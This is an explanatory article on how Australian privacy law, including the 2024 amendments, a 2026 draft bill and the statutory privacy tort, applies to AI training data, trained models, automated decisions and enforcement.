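Developers gather much of their training data from the public web. Information about people there is still personal information, even though anyone can read it. In its October 2024 guidance on training generative AI, the OAIC warned that developers cannot assume they may train on data just because it is publicly available. It added that many photographs and recordings of people contain sensitive information, which developers generally need consent to collect.

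The draft would relax the consent rule considerably by letting entities collect sensitive information from publicly available documents without consent. The department says these could include social media posts, and material would still count as public if any ordinary person could access it by paying or creating an account. The collection would still have to be fair and reasonable, and people who post about an illness may not expect a developer to copy the post.

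A company may want to train AI on records it collected for another purpose. The OAIC advises that if the company cannot clearly show that people would reasonably expect this, it should ask for their consent or give them a meaningful chance to opt out. On Leonard's account of the law, the company needs to do neither if it de-identifies the records before training. A table of purchases is much easier to de-identify than emails or customer-service transcripts, in which people mention names, addresses and relatives in passing.

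A trained model may itself contain personal information, because language models sometimes memorise parts of their training data and can repeat them. If the right prompt would make a model produce someone's private phone number, Leonard's point about capability suggests that the developer holds that number, even if it never meant the model to reveal it. His point about setting also applies. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can filter the answers and block users who try to extract private details, but it loses that control if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). It would have to assess the risk again before release, because a model that was de-identified on the developer's servers could contain personal information once anyone can download it.

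Leonard's analysis applies most directly to the outputs of AI models. When a bank runs a model on a customer and records the score, it collects information about that customer, even if the developer trained the model only on anonymous data. False information counts too, so a chatbot that invents a criminal conviction for a real person produces personal information. The OAIC expects developers to take reasonable steps to make their models accurate.

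The draft would divide responsibility between an AI company and the business that hires it. An AI company that handles data only on its customer's documented instructions, and for the customer's purposes, would be a "processor". The customer, or "controller", would answer for most breaches, but the AI company would remain directly responsible for keeping the data secure and managing it openly. If the AI company used the data to improve its own models without such instructions, it would not be acting as a processor and would be responsible for its own compliance. The Act must bind both companies for this division to apply, so a start-up covered by the small business exemption could not be a processor.

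The draft would also give researchers more freedom by replacing the present exceptions for health and medical research with one for any research about people that uses personal information. The research would need ethical approval and monitoring under the national standards, but if it had both, it would not breach any of the APPs. A hospital and an AI company might use the exception to train a diagnostic model on patients' scans, if the ethics reviewers agreed. The exception would not be limited to universities, but the Privacy Commissioner could restrict the kinds of research it covers.

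### Whether erasure could reach a trained model

The draft bill would let people require a large digital platform to destroy the personal information it holds about them. A platform would count as large if its corporate group had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous financial year, or if it averaged at least 2.5 million monthly users in Australia. The rule covers a broad range of services, probably including the biggest chatbots. A developer that sells models only to other businesses might fall outside it.

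The erasure duty would clearly cover account details, saved conversations and stored profiles, subject to exceptions such as information the platform must keep by law. It would also cover personal information in training datasets that the platform still had, even if it collected them before the law began. The erasure provisions do not mention trained models. Since the duty covers only information the platform "holds", the first issue would be whether the model contains any information about the person who made the request. There is a good argument that it does if it can reproduce that person's details, but probably not if their data only slightly altered some of the model's billions of weights.

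Even if a model contained the information, the platform could rely on an exception that applies when destroying the information is technically impossible or infeasible. The surest way to remove one person's data from a large model is to retrain it without that data, which can cost many millions of dollars. Before relying on the exception, the platform would have to take reasonable steps, such as deleting the person's data from the training set, blocking their details in answers and leaving them out of the next model. The department says an entity is unlikely to qualify for a similar exception to people's right to see their information if it deliberately designed its systems to make access impossible. By the same reasoning, a developer that deliberately kept no record of its training data might struggle to refuse an erasure request. For most people, though, the right to erasure would probably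 lead to changes in datasets and answers, while the existing model stayed in use until the developer replaced it.

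## Disclosure of automated decisions and the right to sue

From 10 December 2026, a business that uses software to help make important decisions about people must disclose this in its privacy policy. The rule does not entitle anyone to an explanation of a particular decision or to human review of it. Since June 2025, people have been able to sue for serious invasions of privacy, but that right does not cover most breaches of the Privacy Act.

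### What a privacy policy must disclose

The disclosure duty comes from the Parliament of Australia's *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024*. It applies to an APP entity that has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one. The program must use personal information about an individual, and the decision must be one that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect that person's rights or interests, for better or worse. Refusing or failing to make a decision counts as making one.

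The entity's privacy policy must then state:

- the kinds of personal information that the programs use
- the kinds of decisions that programs make alone
- the kinds of decisions that programs substantially and directly help people to make

The duty covers decisions made after it begins, even if the entity set up the program or collected the data years earlier.

In May 2026 the regulator, the OAIC, asked for comments on its interpretation of these words in *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026). Under that interpretation, "computer program" includes chatbots and spreadsheets, and a program helps "substantially" if its output is a key factor in a person's decision. A spreadsheet formula that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline so that staff can decide whom to help first would meet this standard, but a formula that only calculates a caller's age from their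 date of birth would not.

### A lender that uses a model's score

Suppose a lender buys an AI model from a software company. The model uses each applicant's income, bank transactions and repayment history to produce a score out of 1,000. A loan officer looks at the score and makes the final decision.

The lender has "arranged for" the program, even if the software company runs it. The score is probably a key factor in the officer's decision, as in the hotline example. The decision affects whether the applicant gets a loan, and the model uses personal information. The lender must therefore disclose the practice.

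The lender's privacy policy would have to say that a program uses income, bank transactions and repayment history to help staff decide loan applications. If the program also rejects everyone who scores below 400, the policy must list loan refusals among the decisions that programs make alone. But the lender does not have to reveal the cut-off, how the model weighs each item, or when it is scoring someone. The OAIC notes that the duty does not cover commercially confidential information about the system.

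A rejected applicant could separately ask to see the personal information the lender holds, which might include the score. But she could not tell from a score of 380 whether the problem was her income, a missed bill or a mistake in the data.

### Pricing and job advertisements

Leonard reads the duty as covering some algorithmic pricing, where software sets different prices for different customers. In *Harder to bluff*, McFadden (2026) quotes him saying that the new requirements include "uses of AI and algorithms for differential pricing" of significant products or services. The explanatory memorandum to the 2024 Act supports this reading.

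It is harder to decide which products are significant. The OAIC gave the example of a fictional online shop that charges a man in a wealthy postcode $100 for a book, while his friend in a country town pays $35, and asked whether the difference significantly affected him and what percentage would be enough. In *Automated Decision Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), the Law Council of Australia, the national lawyers' body, refused to name a percentage, partly because businesses might keep price differences just below it, and said that the practical effect on the customer mattered more. Under Leonard's wording, a personalised mortgage rate would count as significant, but the book probably would not.

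The OAIC also asked about a job site that shows an engineering vacancy mainly to men, because most of the firm's engineers are men. The Law Council thought, on balance, that not showing the advertisement to a woman was a "decision". It acknowledged that *Pintarich* might count against this view. In that 2018 Federal Court tax case, most of the judges thought that a reviewable government decision must involve a human mental process. Applying that requirement here would exempt the most heavily automated systems. It would also be hard to reconcile with the 2024 Act, which expressly refers to decisions that programs make alone.

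### Whether disclosure will help people

The Law Council expected many businesses to publish a generic sentence saying that a computer program may help process whatever information applicants provide, which it thought would satisfy the duty without telling people anything useful. Such a sentence may not satisfy the duty, however, because it does not separate the decisions a program makes alone from those it assists. Even a complete policy is of little use to someone who never reads it. The Law Council wanted businesses to tell people when a program is about to be used on them, with a short summary first and more detail for those who want it.

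Some evidence suggests that outsiders currently know little about automated decisions. In October 2025 the OAIC reviewed 23 federal agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. It found that 17% disclosed doing so in the information they must publish under freedom of information law, and another 9% seemed to be doing so without disclosing it there. The OAIC could not tell whether the other 74% automated decisions. The Law Council said that 74% had not disclosed their use, but some of those agencies may not automate any decisions.

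The OAIC planned to publish guidance by September 2026. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* (2026) warned that the guidance might not settle every question about the duty's scope.

### Explanations and GDPR Article 22

The government's review also proposed giving individuals a right to request meaningful information about how automated decisions are made. The 2024 Act did not create that right, and neither would the Attorney-General's Department's 2026 draft bill. None of the bill's six schedules deals with automated decisions.

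Europeans have stronger rights. Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, legal authority and explicit consent, and provides rights to human review and to contest the decision. In February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's highest court held that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. Western Australia has also gone further than the federal law. Since 1 July 2026, bodies covered by its privacy law have had to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain the process on request and let them ask for human intervention.

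The Law Council had wanted the wording of the Australian duty to follow Article 22, which Leonard criticised in 2020 as ambiguous. For example, because Article 22 says "solely", a lender might try to avoid it by having an officer click "approve" or "reject" after the model has in effect decided. The Australian duty also covers decisions that a program only assists, which avoids this problem, although the meanings of "substantially" and "significantly" are still very much open to dispute. Ambiguity also matters less in a disclosure rule than in a prohibition, because a lender that misreads the Australian duty may have an incomplete privacy policy, while one that misreads Article 22 may have made thousands of unlawful decisions.

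Leonard has also argued that the fault often lies in people's over-reliance on a system. He gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that averaged welfare recipients' annual income from tax records and used the result to claim that they owed money. The software did the arithmetic correctly, but the government wrongly treated the result as proof of a debt. An annual average is a poor guide to what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so the scheme unlawfully demanded money from many people who did not owe it.

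A disclosure duty would not have prevented this, since a privacy policy could have accurately described the use of tax records to calculate debts. The Law Council gave a current example from aged care, where an algorithm sets applicants' funding bands and lawyers report that caseworkers have little authority to depart from them. It wanted the OAIC to consider whether staff actually oversee the decisions. For the lender, a useful measure would be how often its officers overrule the score. If they never do, the model is effectively making the decisions, though the privacy policy might still say that people make them with a program's help.

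### How disclosure can create legal risk

In *Australia's privacy law reforms will challenge regional & global businesses*, Leonard (2023) argued that more detailed statements about the use of personal information would substantially increase businesses' risk of claims under the Australian Consumer Law, which prohibits misleading conduct. The competition regulator, the ACCC, already pursues companies whose practices do not match their statements. Leonard was writing about proposed disclosures on how marketers divide customers into groups, but the argument also applies to automated decisions.

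Leonard gave two examples of courts imposing substantial penalties. Trivago, a hotel comparison site, misled customers about its rankings, in which some accommodation providers paid for prominence. Google did not adequately disclose that it still used location data after people had opted out of some uses. The Google case is probably the more useful warning for businesses that use AI, because the failure seemed inadvertent to Leonard.

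The lender could make a similar mistake. Its policy might correctly say that loan officers decide every application. If the software company later updates the program to reject low-scoring applications automatically, the policy becomes false, perhaps without the lender's lawyers knowing. Leonard advised businesses to keep their disclosures accurate as their practices change. The OAIC likewise expects entities to monitor how suppliers' products make or assist decisions, both during and after procurement.

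This risk gives businesses a reason to write vague disclosures, which the Law Council wants to prevent. But vagueness is not a reliable defence, since an incomplete disclosure can also mislead people, as Google found. Leonard's argument therefore gives businesses more reason to keep track of what software does than to say less about it.

The consumer law also lets people sue for losses caused by misleading conduct, but a rejected borrower would probably struggle to link her loss to a statement in a policy she may never have read.

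### The right to sue for serious invasions of privacy

To succeed under the statutory tort, a plaintiff must establish five things:

- The defendant intruded on the plaintiff's seclusion, for example by watching or recording private activities, or misused information relating to the plaintiff.
- A person in the plaintiff's position would reasonably have expected privacy.
- The invasion was intentional or reckless.
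- The invasion was serious.
- The public interest in the plaintiff's privacy outweighed any competing public interest, such as free expression or public safety.

Misuse includes collecting, using or disclosing information, whether or not the information is true. The plaintiff does not have to prove damage. But carelessness is not enough, because recklessness has its criminal-law meaning, which is roughly knowing of a substantial risk and taking it without justification.

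The defences include express or implied consent, legal authority, and a reasonable belief that the invasion was necessary to prevent a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety. Others come from defamation law, such as fair reporting of public proceedings. The tort does not apply to journalists' professional work, police and intelligence agencies, or people under 18. Other government agencies are exempt when they perform their functions in good faith, which would make the tort difficult to use against a scheme like Robodebt.

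Small businesses are not exempt from the tort. Parliament required courts to interpret it without regard to the rest of the Privacy Act, so people can sue an AI start-up even if it is too small to be bound by the Australian Privacy Principles.

Courts can award damages for emotional distress and, in exceptional cases, punitive damages. Damages for non-financial harm and punitive damages together cannot exceed the greater of $478,550 and the maximum for non-financial harm in defamation cases. The cap does not cover financial loss. An adult must normally sue within a year of learning about the invasion of privacy and within three years of when it happened, although a court can extend the limit to six years.

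### Scraping and accidental leaks

How the tort applies to covert scraping (automatically copying material from websites) would depend largely on where the material came from. If a developer copied a public blog in which someone discusses their divorce, collecting the information can count as misuse, but a reasonable expectation of privacy would be hard to establish because the writer published it. The case would be much stronger if the developer used fake accounts to copy posts from a closed support group for people with depression, because the information concerns health, the members shared it with a limited group, and the developer used deception to get it.

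The developer might argue that it intended only to collect text, not to invade anyone's privacy. The 2024 Act requires the invasion to be intentional or reckless, so this argument could work for a developer whose program copied billions of pages indiscriminately, but it would be weak for one who deliberately joined a private group under a false name. A more practical obstacle to suing is that the members might never find out, and the three-year limit runs even if they don't.

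If they won, a court could order the developer to destroy material "obtained or made as a result of" the invasion. The copied posts would clearly qualify. A model trained on them arguably would too, which could make the tort a greater threat to an existing model than the draft bill's right to erasure. But a court has discretion over the remedy, and might hesitate to destroy a large model because a tiny part of its training data was unlawful.

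Accidental leaks are harder to fit within the tort, which requires intent or recklessness. Suppose a chatbot repeats a patient's diagnosis to a stranger because the developer failed to remove it from the training data. The disclosure could be serious, but the patient would probably lose because the developer was only careless. If the patient reported the leak and the developer left the chatbot running without trying to block the information, a later leak would be much easier to call reckless.

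The same rule gives developers a reason not to test for leaks, because one that tests and ignores the results is easier to sue than one that never tests. The Privacy Act's security rule partly corrects for this, because a developer bound by the Act can breach that rule without knowing about a particular leak. But enforcing the security rule is mainly the regulator's job.

### Suing for a breach of the Privacy Act

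The tort differs from a general right to sue for breaches of the Privacy Act. Suppose the lender carelessly gives its model another customer's record of missed payments and rejects an applicant because of it. The lender may have broken the Act's rule on accuracy, but the mistake was neither intentional nor reckless. The applicant can complain to the OAIC, which can order compensation, but she generally cannot sue the lender for damages herself.

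The review recommended a right to sue in such cases, and the government accepted the recommendation in principle in 2023, but the draft bill leaves it out. Maguire (2026) reported in *Australian privacy experts see major shift in draft law* that critics saw the omission as one of the package's gaps.

Leonard argued in 2020 that a well-equipped regulator made a private right to sue unnecessary. Litigation is a poor remedy for most people. Rob Nicholls noted in IDM that few people know about the statutory tort and that it is expensive to litigate. A broader right would have similar problems. But a regulator has to choose its cases, and someone whose complaint it does not pursue may have no other practical remedy. The Attorney-General's Department says that demand on the OAIC is increasing and proposes that people generally complain first to the business, which would have 60 days to respond.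 Leonard's argument depends on the regulator having enough staff and money to handle the remaining complaints.

The 2024 Act provides a partial substitute. If a court finds that an entity has breached one of the Act's main penalty provisions, it can order the entity to compensate individuals. Individuals can apply for this order themselves within six years of the breach. But the regulator must first bring a penalty case, so individuals still depend on which cases it chooses to bring.

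### Enforcement since the 2024 Act

The 2024 Act also gave the regulator more ways to penalise ordinary breaches. The table shows the three levels of penalty, with examples inferred from the law. The Act sets the lower two in penalty units, worth $330 each when it passed, and a court can fine a company up to five times the basic maximum.

| Type of breach | Maximum for a company at the 2024 rate | Possible example involving AI |
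|---|---|---|
| Serious interference with privacy | $50 million or more | Training a model on many patients' records without a lawful basis |
| Other interference with privacy | $3.3 million | Failing to take reasonable steps to check the accuracy of a customer's score |
| Specified breaches, mostly administrative | $330,000 | Leaving automated decisions out of a privacy policy |

When deciding whether a breach is serious, a court can consider how many people it affected, how sensitive the information was, and whether poor systems contributed to it. The last factor gives some legal weight to the internal controls that Leonard emphasised in 2020. The regulator can also search premises under a warrant and, with the minister's approval, hold public inquiries into particular practices.

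If a business omits a required disclosure, the regulator can issue an infringement notice, which demands payment, or a compliance notice, which tells the business to fix the problem. If the business complies with a compliance notice, the regulator cannot seek a court penalty for the same conduct. Some businesses might therefore risk waiting for the regulator to contact them before disclosing, although they could not be sure which notice they would get.

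In February 2026, six months before the government released the draft bill, Leonard told McFadden that the first round had already brought "substantially higher enforcement risk" for many digital marketing practices. He also said that investigations and the regulator's enforcement resources had increased. The OAIC's priorities, he noted, included data brokers and the use of AI, and in January it had begun a targeted review of privacy policies, starting with businesses that collect information in person, such as car hire companies and real estate agents.
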